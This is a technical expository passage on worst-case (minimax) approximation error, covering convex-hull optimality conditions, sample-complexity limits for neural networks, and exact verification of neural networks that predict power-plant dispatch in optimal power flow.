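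The weights also give a lower bound that anyone can check. For every combination q of the basis functions, Σ λᵢσᵢq(xᵢ) = 0, so the weighted average of the signed errors of q is Σ λᵢσᵢf(xᵢ), which does not depend on q. Since an average cannot exceed the largest error, no fit in the class has a worst-case error below that number. De la Vallée Poussin's bound for polynomials in one variable is a special case.

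For the minimax line fitted to eˣ, the weights are 0.210 at −1, 0.5 at 0.161 and 0.290 at 1, which give the known minimax error of 0.279. Under the Haar condition on an interval, cancellation forces the signs to alternate, so the convex-hull condition reduces to equioscillation.

### The product xy on a square

Let the reference function be xy on the square [−1, 1]², and let the fit be a + bx + cy. The best fit is zero, so the error is xy, which reaches size 1 only at the four corners. The basis vector at (x, y) is (1, x, y), and multiplying it by the sign of the error gives the last column below.

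| Corner | Error | Signed basis vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (1, −1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1, −1) |

The four vectors add up to (0, 0, 0), so equal weights of 1/4 satisfy the condition, and no affine function has a worst-case error below 1.

Geometrically, the proof works because the corners with positive error are the ends of one diagonal, those with negative error are the ends of the other, and the diagonals cross at the centre. *Chebyshev approximation for multivariate functions* (2015) states the general rule for affine fits: the convex hull of the extreme points with positive error must share a point with the convex hull of those with negative error. For polynomials of higher degree, the hulls must meet in the space of basis vectors. *Chebyshev multivariate polynomial approximation and point reduction procedure*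 (2017) checks whether they do by solving a convex quadratic problem, which is routine for a computer.

The zero function is also the least-squares fit to xy. For inputs spread evenly over the square, its mean error is 0.25, and its error exceeds 0.9 on only about 0.5% of the square. The gap between mean and worst-case error widens with more inputs. For the product of ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, zero is still the best affine fit. Its mean error is 1/1,024, but its worst-case error is 1, which occurs at all 1,024 corners. The error exceeds one half on about four billionths of the domain, so random tests would be very unlikely to find an error that large, although a single test at any corner would.

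Four of those corners are enough for the proof. Two are the corner with every coordinate equal to 1 and its opposite, where the product is 1. The other two are the same corners with the sign of the first coordinate changed, where the product is −1. Both pairs have the centre of the domain as their midpoint. A fit can therefore be proved optimal with weights that leave out 1,020 of its worst inputs.

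Some two-input problems retain a form of alternation. When xy is approximated by zero on the square, the error changes sign from each corner to the next. Goldsztejn cites Harold Shapiro's result that 2n points on an ellipse, with signs that alternate around it, rule out any improvement by a polynomial of degree n − 1. The four corners lie on a circle, so they are the case n = 2.

Other reference functions produce different patterns. The best affine fit to x² + y² on the same square is the constant 1, with an error of 1 at every corner and −1 at the centre. On a disc of radius 1, the best fit is the constant 1/2, and the extreme points are the centre and every point of the edge. A tester cannot know which pattern to expect without solving the problem.

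### The DexTAR robot

The DexTAR is a robot with four rigid bars joined by hinges. Two motors turn two of the hinges, and the bars move a tool in a plane. The robot's direct model converts the two motor angles into the tool's position. Goldsztejn approximates each coordinate of that position by a cubic polynomial in the angles, with largest errors of 0.53 mm and 0.28 mm.

A cubic in two variables has ten coefficients, so a proof that it is the minimax fit needs at most eleven extreme points. It needs at least five, because for any four points there is a cubic whose signs match those of the errors there, and subtracting a small multiple of it from the fit would reduce all four errors. The error of 0.53 mm therefore occurs at five or more pairs of angles, and the estimated coordinate is too large at some of them and too small at others.

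The inverse model converts a tool position into motor angles. Goldsztejn fitted polynomials to it on a 40 mm by 40 mm square. The errors below are in radians.

| Degree | Coefficients | Extreme points, first angle | Largest error, first angle | Extreme points, second angle | Largest error, second angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.0494 | 4 | 0.1507 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.0079 | 7 | 0.0546 |
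| 3 | 10 | 9 | 0.0014 | 9 | 0.0179 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 0.0002 | 13 | 0.0060 |

The cubics have fewer extreme points than coefficients, which cannot happen for polynomials in one variable. Each cubic has ten coefficients, but the largest error for the second angle is about one degree, 13 times the largest error for the first.

The lengths of the bars are enough to locate the extreme points for the affine fit to the first angle. The tool positions run from 0 to 40 mm horizontally and from 2 to 42 mm vertically. Three of the four extreme points are the corners (0, 2), (40, 2) and (40, 42), and the fourth is on the left edge, near (0, 31). The fit is too high at (0, 2) and (40, 42) and too low at the other two points. The line joining the first pair crosses the line joining the second, as the rule for affine fits requires. The error at the remaining corner, (0, 42), is only about 0.033.

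To find these fits, Goldsztejn first solved the problem on a grid of 36 × 36 inputs, then used Newton's method to move the extreme points off the grid to their exact positions. The grid was fine enough for the robot: for the cubic in the second angle, the error computed on the grid was about 0.1% below the minimax error. For a version of Runge's function with several inputs, Goldsztejn kept the grid to at most 1,296 points. That allows 36 values per input with two inputs, 10 with three and 6 with four. With seven or more inputs, it allows only two values each, which are the corners. Even with three inputs, the error computed on the grid for a quadratic fit was about 6% too small.

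One of these fits, a polynomial of degree 5 in two variables, was not minimax, although the calculation produced equal errors of 0.0399 at all the selected points and a search of the whole domain found no larger error. A user who relied on equal peaks would have accepted it, but some of the weights were negative, which a minimax fit does not allow. Two of the selected points were wrong, and Goldsztejn found the correct polynomial with a method similar to Remez's.

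### The condition for a neural network

A neural network's output usually depends on its parameters in a nonlinear way, so the network has no fixed basis functions. For small changes to the parameters, though, the gradient does the same job. Let g(x, w) be the output at input x for a network with p parameters w, and let ∇g(x, w) be the list of p rates at which the output changes with each parameter. Suppose that the input domain is closed and bounded, that these rates vary continuously, and that the parameters are at a local minimax optimum, where no small change reduces the worst-case error. If that error is not zero, there are at most p + 1 worst inputs xᵢ, with error signs σᵢ and nonnegative weights λᵢ that add up to 1, for which

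λ₁σ₁∇g(x₁, w) + … + λₖσₖ∇g(xₖ, w) = 0.

The reasoning is the same as for polynomials. If the signed gradients could not cancel, some direction in parameter space would move the output towards the reference function at every worst input. A small step in that direction would reduce all the largest errors, so the parameters would not be at a local optimum. When the model is a combination of fixed basis functions, the gradient with respect to its coefficients is φ(x), so the equation reduces to the earlier one.

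For a network, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, suppose a network with two parameters, a·tanh(bx), is fitted to the reference function x between −1 and 1. At a = b = 0, the output is zero everywhere and the worst-case error is 1, at both ends. The output's rates of change with respect to a and b are both zero at every input, so any weights satisfy the equation. Yet a = b = 0.1 reduces the worst-case error to 0.990, and a = 10 with b = 0.1 reduces it to 0.003.

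Even a true local optimum may be far from the best fit. Suppose the network a·max(0, wx + b) is fitted to the reference function f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1. With a = 1, w = 0 and b = −1, its output is zero and stays zero after any small change to the parameters, so no small change can improve the worst-case error of 1. But a = 1, w = 1 and b = 0 reproduce the reference function exactly. This cannot happen with fixed basis functions, because the worst-case error is then a convex function of the coefficients, so every local minimum is global.

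The limit of p + 1 inputs is also of little use when p is large. It is eleven for the robot's cubics and 1,000,001 for a network with a million parameters. Writing down a million gradients for such a network would take about 10¹² numbers. Fewer inputs may be enough, but only if their gradients are linearly dependent, and the equation can only be used to check worst inputs that someone has already found. Most networks are also trained to reduce average error, which does not require the gradients at their worst inputs to cancel.

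### Published conditions for networks

Mathematicians had optimality conditions for general nonlinear models before anyone applied them to neural networks. *多変数チビシェフ近似問題に対する最適性条件* (Kawasaki, 1991) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a local best fit. *A Unified Study of Necessary and Sufficient Optimality Conditions* (Dolgopolik, 2020) covered first-order conditions, which use gradients, and second-order conditions, which also use curvature. Curvature matters when all the gradients are zero but an improvement is still possible, as can happen with a·tanh(bx). *Alternance Theorems and Chebyshev Splines Approximation* (Crouzeix, Sukhorukova and Ugon, 2018) derived local conditions for curves made of polynomial pieces whose joints can move. Such curves resemble a small network with one input because the joint positions are nonlinear parameters.

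*KKT-based optimality conditions for neural network approximation* (2025) applies standard conditions from constrained optimisation to networks with at most one hidden layer, fitted at a finite set of points. For the worst-case error, two convex hulls must again overlap, one built from the points with the largest positive error and the other from those with the largest negative error. For the sum of absolute errors, which is the mean error times the number of points, the condition involves every point in the set. The worst-case condition therefore needs less data to check, but only after a search has found the right points. Since the set is finite, the condition also does not cover errors between its points.

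Stronger results exist for very simple networks. A network with no hidden layer applies one fixed function, usually an increasing one, to a weighted sum of its inputs. *Deep Learning with Nonsmooth Objectives* (2021) trains such a network by bisection. The method picks an error level and checks whether any weights keep the error within that level at every data point. It lowers the level if such weights exist and raises it if they don't. If the function is increasing, each check only requires solving a set of linear inequalities, so the method can get as close to the global optimum for the data as the user wants.

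The alternation rule holds again when there is one input and the reference function is convex. *Optimal Function Approximation with Relu Neural Networks* (2019) shows that, for networks whose output is made of straight pieces, the best fit with a given number of pieces is unique. For x² between −1 and 1, the best fit with k pieces divides the interval equally and has a worst-case error of 1/(2k²). The error reaches that size at the k + 1 ends of the pieces and, with the opposite sign, at their k midpoints. It therefore alternates at 2k + 1 points, again one more than the number of parameters, since a continuous line of k pieces has 2k.

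Deeper networks lack such a rule, and they are also harder to train for worst-case error. *Difference of Convex (DC) approach for neural network approximation with uniform loss* (2026) describes this kind of training as still less developed than least-squares training, because the largest error is neither a smooth nor a convex function of the parameters. This may make the usual stochastic gradient methods unsuitable. The paper instead writes the problem as a difference of two convex functions, for which specialised algorithms exist, and compares its results with those of Adamax, a common gradient method.

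More is known in theory about how small the error can be. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) gives the exact rate at which the worst-case error can fall as networks grow wider and deeper, for reference functions of a given smoothness and networks with bounded parameters. The rate applies to the best possible choice of parameters, so a trained network can have a much larger error, and its largest errors can be anywhere in the domain.

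## Neural networks fitted to samples: small average error, large errors somewhere

In 2022 the mathematicians Julius Berner, Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender trained a neural network on 1,000 random samples of the function

log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x).

The target function is a slow wave with a fast ripple on top, and its values span about 3 units. The trained network had a mean error of 0.0028 and a maximum error of 0.19, about 68 times the mean. The large errors were confined to small parts of the input domain. Given the mean, the error can exceed 0.095, half its maximum, on at most 3% of inputs.

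A shortage of data does not explain the error of 0.19. Among 1,000 random points on an interval of length 1, the widest gap between neighbours is typically about 0.0075. The function's second derivative never exceeds about 2,500 in absolute value, so joining neighbouring samples with straight lines would keep the error below about 0.02, or about 0.07 on an interval twice as long. A neural network with one hidden layer can output exactly these joined lines, so a network with a much smaller worst-case error existed, but training did not produce it.

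Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, had already found that trained networks did relatively poorly on functions that networks can, in theory, approximate very well. They also described a way of fitting networks that closes this gap. The method is guaranteed to match the best existing methods but not to beat them.

### How many samples a worst-case guarantee needs

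With more inputs, the samples themselves become the obstacle. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved this for ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose a developer knows only that the reference function is some ReLU network with

- d inputs, each between 0 and 1,
- L layers, counting the output layer, which does not replace negative results, and
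- weights and biases no larger than c in size, where c is greater than 1.

The developer may evaluate the reference function at m inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier values, and may then use any training method. To guarantee a worst-case error of at most ε for every reference function of this kind, m must grow exponentially with both d and L. For the root-mean-square error, polynomially many samples are enough.

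The idea of the proof is that a small network can produce a spike so narrow that the samples miss it. A spike centred at an input y can be built by hand, for any L of at least 3:

1. In the first layer, two units for each input compute c·max(0, xᵢ − yᵢ) and c·max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ). Together they give c times the distance between xᵢ and yᵢ.
2. A unit in the second layer adds up these distances, multiplies the total by c, subtracts it from a small bias b, and replaces a negative result with zero.
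3. Each of the remaining L − 2 layers multiplies the result by c.

The output is h = bc^(L−2) at y. It falls to zero where the absolute coordinate differences from y add up to h/c^L, and stays zero beyond that. Changing the sign of the last weight turns the spike upside down.

If every sample misses the spike, the developer sees only zeros, whether the spike points up or down. Any model must then be wrong by at least h at y for one of the two. Choosing inputs adaptively does not help, because a run of zeros gives no hint about where to look next. To rule out all spikes higher than ε, the samples must leave no room for one anywhere in the cube. One sample rules out only the centres within a region of volume (2ε/c^L)^d/d!, so

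m ≥ d! × (c^L/(2ε))^d.

For c = 2, L = 7 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 6,400 samples with one input and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁹ with 15 inputs. Adding an eighth layer with 15 inputs multiplies the number of samples by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Yet the spike network with 15 inputs and seven layers has only 96 non-zero weights and biases. Missing a spike of height 0.01 would add about 4 × 10⁻⁷³ to the mean error, so it would not prevent a small average error.

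### The theory-to-practice gap

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, had proved an earlier result of this kind. They considered functions that networks approximate at a rate α, meaning that for every n some network with at most n non-zero weights has a worst-case error of at most n^(−α). A large α means that small networks are enough. Grohs and Voigtlaender then asked how fast the error can fall with the number of samples m. If the networks have at most ℓ layers, with ℓ at least 3, and the limit on the size of their weights does not grow with n, the best guaranteed worst-case error falls roughly as m^(−β), where

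β = (1/d) × α/(α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋)

and ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is half of ℓ, rounded down. However large α is, β stays below 1/d.

With ten inputs, three layers and α = 10, halving the error takes only about 7% more weights, because 2^(1/10) is about 1.07. But β is 1/11, so halving the guaranteed worst-case error takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as many samples. For the root-mean-square error, 4.6 times as many are enough, although a method that achieves this may need an impractical amount of computation. When the number of layers is unlimited, β is zero, so the guaranteed worst-case error does not shrink as a power of m.

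Polynomials have no such gap, because for the classical families of smooth functions, the worst-case error falls as fast with the number of samples as with the number of coefficients. High-dimensional polynomials still need many coefficients (184,756 for degree 10 in ten variables), but that difficulty is visible in the size of the model. A network with only 96 non-zero parameters can contain a spike that no feasible sample would reveal.

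*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) extended the result to error measures that average the p-th power of the error and then take the p-th root. This gives the mean error for p = 1 and the root-mean-square error for p = 2, and it approaches the worst-case error as p grows. The guaranteed error can fall at a rate of at most 1/p + β, with β as above. In the ten-input example, the rate is at most 1.09 for the mean error, 0.59 for the root-mean-square error and 0.09 for the worst-case error.

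The 1/p arises because any N samples leave an empty region with a volume of roughly 1/N. An error of size 1 throughout that region adds about 1/N to the mean error and about 1/√N to the root-mean-square error, but makes the worst-case error 1. Grohs and colleagues also show that, wherever the N samples are, at least half of the unit cube is further than N^(−1/d)/4 from all of them, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. For a million samples, that distance is 0.06 with ten inputs and 0.22 with a hundred. A spike placed at random is therefore likely to fall in a gap, so choosing the samples at random does not solve the problem.

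The limit is stricter still when the input is itself a function, as in a model that forecasts the weather from the atmosphere's whole temperature field. Grohs and colleagues proved that, for two standard types of network built for such problems, the guaranteed worst-case error over a compact set of input functions cannot fall as fast as any inverse power of the number of samples.

### What a small mean error implies with several inputs

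With one input, a Lipschitz constant was enough to turn a small mean error into a useful limit on the largest error. The same argument works for d inputs in the unit cube, but the limit weakens quickly as d grows.

Let the distance between two inputs again be the largest difference in any coordinate, and suppose that the size of the error changes by at most K times the distance. If the error reaches M at some input, it is at least M − Kt at distance t from there. The inputs within distance t of a point well inside the cube fill a smaller cube with sides of 2t. At a corner, most of that smaller cube lies outside the domain, and only a volume of t^d remains. No other position leaves less. The error therefore exceeds any level s below M on a volume of at least ((M − s)/K)^d, provided that M is no larger than K. Integrating this volume over s from 0 to M gives a lower limit on the mean error,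 which rearranges to

M^(d+1) ≤ (d + 1) × K^d × mean error.

The table below uses K = 10. The last column shows how small the mean error must be to keep the limit at 0.14.

| Inputs | Limit on the largest error when the mean error is 0.001 | Mean error needed for a limit of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10 | 5.4 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |

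A limit of 5.4 is useless for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. No tighter limit is possible without further information, because a spike at a corner that falls away with slope K makes the two sides of the inequality equal.

The same spike well inside the cube would contribute 2^d times as much to the mean error. With ten inputs, a spike at a corner therefore adds only 1/1,024 as much to the mean error as one in the interior, and random test inputs are 1,024 times less likely to land on it. If the tester knew that the peak was well inside, the limit of 5.4 would fall to 2.9. Least-squares polynomials are least accurate at the ends of an interval for a related reason. Whether a particular network errs most at its corners depends on the network and the reference function. Testing every corner takes little computation with ten inputs, when there are 1,024 corners, but with 30 inputs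 there are more than a billion.

### Smoother networks

A limit on the slope still allows a sharp peak. If higher derivatives are limited too, the error has to rise and fall more gradually, and a large error must occupy more of the domain. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, use a classical inequality to express this:

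M ≤ C × S^(d/(2α+d)) × (root-mean-square error)^(2α/(2α+d)).

Here α is the order of smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives, S is the bound on those derivatives, and C is a constant that does not depend on the particular error. If C and S are both 1, there are eight inputs, and the root-mean-square error is 0.001, the upper bound on the largest error is 0.25 for α = 1, 0.01 for α = 8 and 0.002 for α = 40.

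The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, so the argument cannot use an α above 1, however smooth the reference function is. Ding and colleagues proved that this matters for least-squares training. For some reference functions, the trained network's worst-case error falls no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)) with n samples, even under favourable conditions that include evenly spread inputs, bounded noise, a smooth reference function and a limit on the network's slope. The same network, if suitably sized, can have a root-mean-square error that falls at the best possible rate. For a reference function with eight inputs and smoothness of order 8, that rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the root-mean-square error takes 8 times as many samples, while halving the worst-case error takes at least 512 times as many.

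Their remedy is to replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as SiLU, which is x·eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and is common in large language models. They fitted three small networks with similar numbers of parameters to noisy samples of a function of eight inputs, training each network 100 times. One of the smooth networks had skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make training easier. The largest errors below are the largest found among 10,000 random test inputs.

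| Network | Root-mean-square error, 512 samples | Largest error, 512 samples | Root-mean-square error, 2,048 samples | Largest error, 2,048 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.692 | 2.09 | 0.289 | 1.51 |
| SiLU | 0.723 | 1.92 | 0.258 | 1.18 |
| SiLU with skip connections | 0.625 | 2.01 | 0.217 | 1.01 |

Quadrupling the number of samples reduced the ReLU network's root-mean-square error by 58%, but its largest error by only 28%. For the smooth network with skip connections, the reductions were 65% and 50%. At 512 samples, the plain SiLU network had the highest root-mean-square error but the lowest sampled maximum error, so choosing a network by average error would have ruled it out.

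Ding and colleagues derive worst-case rates for smooth networks that depend on the structure of the reference function instead of its number of inputs. They assume that the best-fitting network has limited derivatives of every order on the whole domain, but they prove only that a suitable network has limited derivatives on a part of the domain whose volume can be as close to 1 as one likes. They found the derivatives hard to control in the small remaining regions, where the worst-case error may occur.

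### Correcting a sampled maximum

A tester who knows the Lipschitz constant K of the error can also say how far a sampled maximum might be from the worst case. Let ρ be the largest distance from any input in the domain to the nearest tested one. The error at an untested input can exceed the error at its nearest tested neighbour by at most Kρ, so

sampled maximum ≤ worst-case error ≤ sampled maximum + Kρ.

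The right-hand side is a certified bound. Foucart (2025), in *Learning the Maximum of a Hölder Function from Inexact Data*, proved that the best single estimate adds half of the correction, Kρ/2, to the sampled maximum. This estimate is off by at most Kρ/2, and no other rule based on the same test inputs has a smaller worst-case error over all possible functions. If the measured errors are uncertain by up to δ, for example because the reference output comes from an imprecise simulation, the same estimate is still optimal, but it can be off by up to Kρ/2 + δ.

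The test results often allow a smaller certified bound. At any input x, the error is at most

u(x) = the smallest value of (measured error at xᵢ) + K × (distance from x to xᵢ) over all tested inputs xᵢ.

The highest value of u over the domain is a certified bound. It is also the smallest bound that the data can support, because u agrees with every test and respects the limit on the slope, so the true error could be u itself. With one input, the highest point of u between two neighbouring tests is half the sum of their errors and K times the gap. For errors of 0.030 and 0.034 at inputs 0.001 apart, with K = 10, the error between them cannot exceed 0.037. Beyond the last test, the limit at the end of the interval is the last measured error plus K times the remaining distance. (Foucart's explicit formula for one input gives only half of this at the two ends, so anyone using it as a bound should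 correct it.)

Making ρ small can require a very large number of tests. In the d-dimensional unit cube, m tests can reduce ρ to about 1/(2m^(1/d)) at best, by dividing the cube into equal cells and testing the centre of each. With K = 10 and one input, 1,000 tests leave a correction Kρ of 0.005. With ten inputs, a million tests leave a correction of at least 1.26, and reducing it to 0.005 would take 10³⁰ tests.

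The correction is also reliable only if K is. The size of the error is the absolute difference between the network and the reference function, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of theirs. The network's weights give a provable, though often loose, upper limit on its constant. The limit for the reference function has to come from knowledge of the problem. If a tester instead estimates K from the steepest change between samples, both the estimate and the sampled maximum will miss a narrow spike that lies between samples.

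### Learning an unknown function and checking a known network

The theorem of Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender concerns learning an unknown reference function from samples. A tester who already has a trained network knows more, because the network's weights determine its output at every input. The tester can sometimes use the weights to calculate the worst case exactly, as engineers have done for networks that set the output of power plants. This calculation does not need exponentially many samples, although it can be slow for other reasons.

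Knowing the weights is not enough to bound the network's largest error if the reference function is available only through samples. The error depends on both functions, and the reference function could have a spike between the samples where the network is flat. When the reference is a formula or a set of equations, a proof can cover both functions. When it is a laboratory experiment or a simulation that engineers can run but not analyse, the limits on sampling still apply to the error, even if the network is fully known.

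Another reply is that the theorem covers every network of a given architecture, including networks with spikes that nobody would expect in practice. Grohs and Voigtlaender themselves write that their result rules out deep learning where high uniform accuracy is needed, "at least if the only available information" is that networks can approximate the function well. Developers often know more than that, and the right knowledge can make the problem manageable.

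van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, give an example with n inputs that each take one of two values. If the reference function is a bounded polynomial of degree k, the number of noisy samples needed for a given worst-case error grows as n^(k+1). For 100 inputs and degree 2, that is a million, times a constant, while the domain contains about 10³⁰ inputs. If the polynomial is instead a sum of at most s basic terms, with s no larger than n, the number grows as ns², which is 10,000 for ten terms. Without noise, the requirements fall to n^k and ns.

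Van Doornmalen and colleagues wanted a worst-case guarantee because they planned to optimise over the fitted model. An optimiser searches for the input with the best predicted value, and that value may be the best only because of a large error in the favourable direction. The mean error over random inputs is therefore a poor guide to the model's accuracy at the chosen input.

Such guarantees depend on the assumption about the reference function, and samples cannot fully check it. If the function is a low-degree polynomial plus one narrow spike, the samples will probably fit the polynomial perfectly and the guarantee will be false. Evidence against the spike has to come from elsewhere, such as a physical law or the way the function was built. Developers can also search for inputs with large errors and add them to the training data, which makes better use of a fixed number of samples than choosing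 them at random. But as long as the error is zero at every input tried, the results give no information about where the spike is.

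## Neural networks that set power-plant output

The operator of a power grid must decide how much electricity each plant produces. Production must match demand, no plant or transmission line may exceed its limits, and the cost should be as low as possible. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow. Its input is the loads, which are the power that customers draw at each point of the grid, and its solution is the dispatch, which is the output of each plant. For example, suppose a town that needs d MW can buy from a cheap plant, behind a line that carries at most 80 MW, and from an expensive plant nearby. The best dispatch takes min(d, 80) MW from the cheap plant and the rest, max(0, d − 80) MW, from the expensive one.

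The full equations for alternating current are nonlinear, so engineers often use a linear approximation called DC optimal power flow, which assumes that voltage magnitudes are constant. A solver handles one such problem quickly. But wind, sunshine and demand are uncertain, so operators need solutions for many scenarios in close to real time. A neural network trained on solved examples can approximate these solutions about a hundred times faster than the solver.

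*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate such a network's worst case over the whole input domain. Its main measure is the violation, the number of megawatts by which a predicted dispatch breaks the limit of a plant or line.

### Turning each ReLU into a binary choice

Once we know which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero), the rest of the network is linear. Let a be the input of a ReLU and z its output, and suppose that a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Let b be 0 or 1, and require that

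z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·b and z ≤ a − l(1 − b).

If b is 1, these conditions force z to equal a, which is possible only when a is not negative. If b is 0, they force z to be 0, which is possible only when a is not positive. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Finding the largest violation under them is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and the objective and constraints are linear.

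A small example shows what the solver does. Let x and y be the deviations of two loads from their normal values, each between −1 and 1, and let the network's output be max(0, x + y) − max(0, x). With both ReLUs on, the output is y, which is at most 1. With only the first on, it is x + y, which is also at most 1 because x is at most 0. With only the second on, it is −x, which is at most 0, and with both off it is 0. The largest output is therefore exactly 1.

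The networks that Venzke and colleagues trained have 150 ReLUs, which allow about 10⁴⁵ combinations of on and off. The solver uses branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. It lets some of the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the violation for a whole group of combinations. If that limit is below a violation it has already found, it discards the group. When no groups remain, the largest violation found is the worst case, and the solver returns the loads that cause it.

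To speed up the search, Venzke and colleagues set 80% of the weights to zero during training and computed tight values of l and u for each ReLU. They also fixed the state of the ReLUs that were always on or always off in the training and test samples, about 56% of the total. This weakens the guarantee, because a ReLU they fixed could still switch at some unsampled combination of loads, and the program would then describe the network incorrectly there. The worst cases below are exact if none of the fixed ReLUs switches anywhere in the domain.

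### What the averages and the samples missed

Venzke and colleagues used seven standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, plants and loads connect. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they solved 100,000 random cases and trained five networks, using 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing. The table gives violations of plant limits in megawatts, averaged over the five networks. The sampled maximum covers all 100,000 cases, including those used for training.

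| Buses | Loads | Average violation on the test set | Sampled maximum | Exact worst case | Worst case divided by sampled maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 |
| 57 | 42 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| 118 | 99 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 |
| 162 | 113 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 199 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 |

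On the 118-bus grid, the average violation was 8.2 MW and the largest among 100,000 samples was 149 MW. The exact worst case was 998 MW, which is 24% of the grid's maximum total load and roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. For the grid's lines, the sampled maximum was 16 MW and the worst case was 511 MW.

Across all the grids, for plants and lines together, the worst case averaged 6.7 times the sampled maximum and 255 times the test-set average. One extreme ratio, 32.7 for the lines of the 118-bus grid, raises the 6.7 average considerably. For plants alone, the worst case averaged 5.0 times the sampled maximum.

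The calculation can also rule out overloads. On the 57-bus grid, none of the samples overloaded a line, and the program showed that no combination of loads in the domain could.

Many of the worst violations occurred at the slack generator, the one plant whose output the network does not predict. This plant has to supply the difference between the total load and the predicted output of the other plants, so if those predictions all err slightly in the same direction, the errors add up there. In 18 of the 35 networks, the worst plant violation was at the slack generator, and in 24 of the 35, the worst line violation was on a line connected to its bus.

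The whole calculation took about five minutes per network on a laptop. Comparing the network's dispatch with the optimal one took longer, because the program must also describe the optimal dispatch. Venzke and colleagues added the equations that any optimal dispatch satisfies. These equations add a binary choice for each limit, since either the dispatch reaches the limit or relaxing the limit would save no money. On the 118-bus grid, the largest difference for any plant was 35% of its operating range in the samples and 266% in the exact calculation. The exact calculation took 26 minutes, including the time to find the largest extra cost. For the grids with 162 and 300 buses, the solver did not finish within three hours.

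The worst extra cost on the 118-bus grid was only 1.6%, so a buyer who looked only at cost would have seen little wrong. A dispatch that breaks limits can cost less than the optimum, which has to respect them.

A low mean error does not identify the safer network either. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also trained ordinary networks for the 118-bus grid with the same load ranges, in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations* (2021) and *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks* (2022). The 2021 network had a mean error of 0.68% and a worst plant violation of 572 MW, compared with 0.31% and 998 MW for Venzke and colleagues' network and 0.13% and 2,374 MW for the 2022 network. The network with the smallest mean error therefore had the largest worst violation. These are only three results, from networks of different sizes trained on different amounts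 of data, and the papers may have scaled the mean error differently.

### Why the worst loads were at the boundary

The loads that caused the worst cases were at the boundary of the domain. To test how far the problem extended inwards, Venzke and colleagues kept the same networks but trimmed 8 percentage points from both ends of each load's range, leaving 68% to 92% of its maximum. For the three grids they plotted, with 39, 57 and 118 buses, every worst case fell to less than 20% of its original value. They concluded that a developer can improve a guarantee by training a network on a wider domain than the one it has to be certified for.

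Like the networks, least-squares polynomials are fitted by minimising an average error. They also have their largest errors at the ends of the interval, so trimming helps them too. For the least-squares line fitted to eˣ, keeping only the middle 60% of the interval reduces the worst-case error from 0.439 to 0.180. Trimming would not reduce the worst-case error of the minimax line, which has an equally large error inside the interval.

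The resemblance explains only part of the result, because the polynomial's data reached the ends of its interval, while the networks' data did not come near the corners of the load domain. A load spread evenly between 60% and 100% has a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points around its midpoint. Every load is 20 points from the midpoint at a corner of the original domain and 12 points from it at a corner of the trimmed domain. The trimmed corners are therefore about as far from the centre as an ordinary training sample, but the original corners are 1.7 times as far, so the network had to extrapolate there.

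The gap between the worst case and random samples also depends on the number of loads. If an error depends linearly on n loads and is equally sensitive to all of them, its largest value, at a corner, is √(3n) standard deviations above its average. With three loads, the largest error among 100,000 random samples comes close to this worst case. With 199 loads, the largest sampled error is only about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, and the worst case is about 5.5 times as far from it. The ratios in the table rise similarly with the number of loads, so much of the gap would exist even if the network had no special weakness near the boundary. But trimming would reduce a linear error only to 60% of its original size. The drop below 20% suggests that the networks' errors also grew faster than linearly towards the boundary.

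A developer who trains a network on a wider domain still has to compute the worst case on the narrower one, because the worst inputs may not be at the boundary. Training data for the wider domain can also be hard to obtain. Certifying a network up to 100% load with this method would require training data from above 100%, but Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% because the power flow problem often has no solution at higher loads, which would leave the network with no correct answers to learn from.

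### Bound propagation during training

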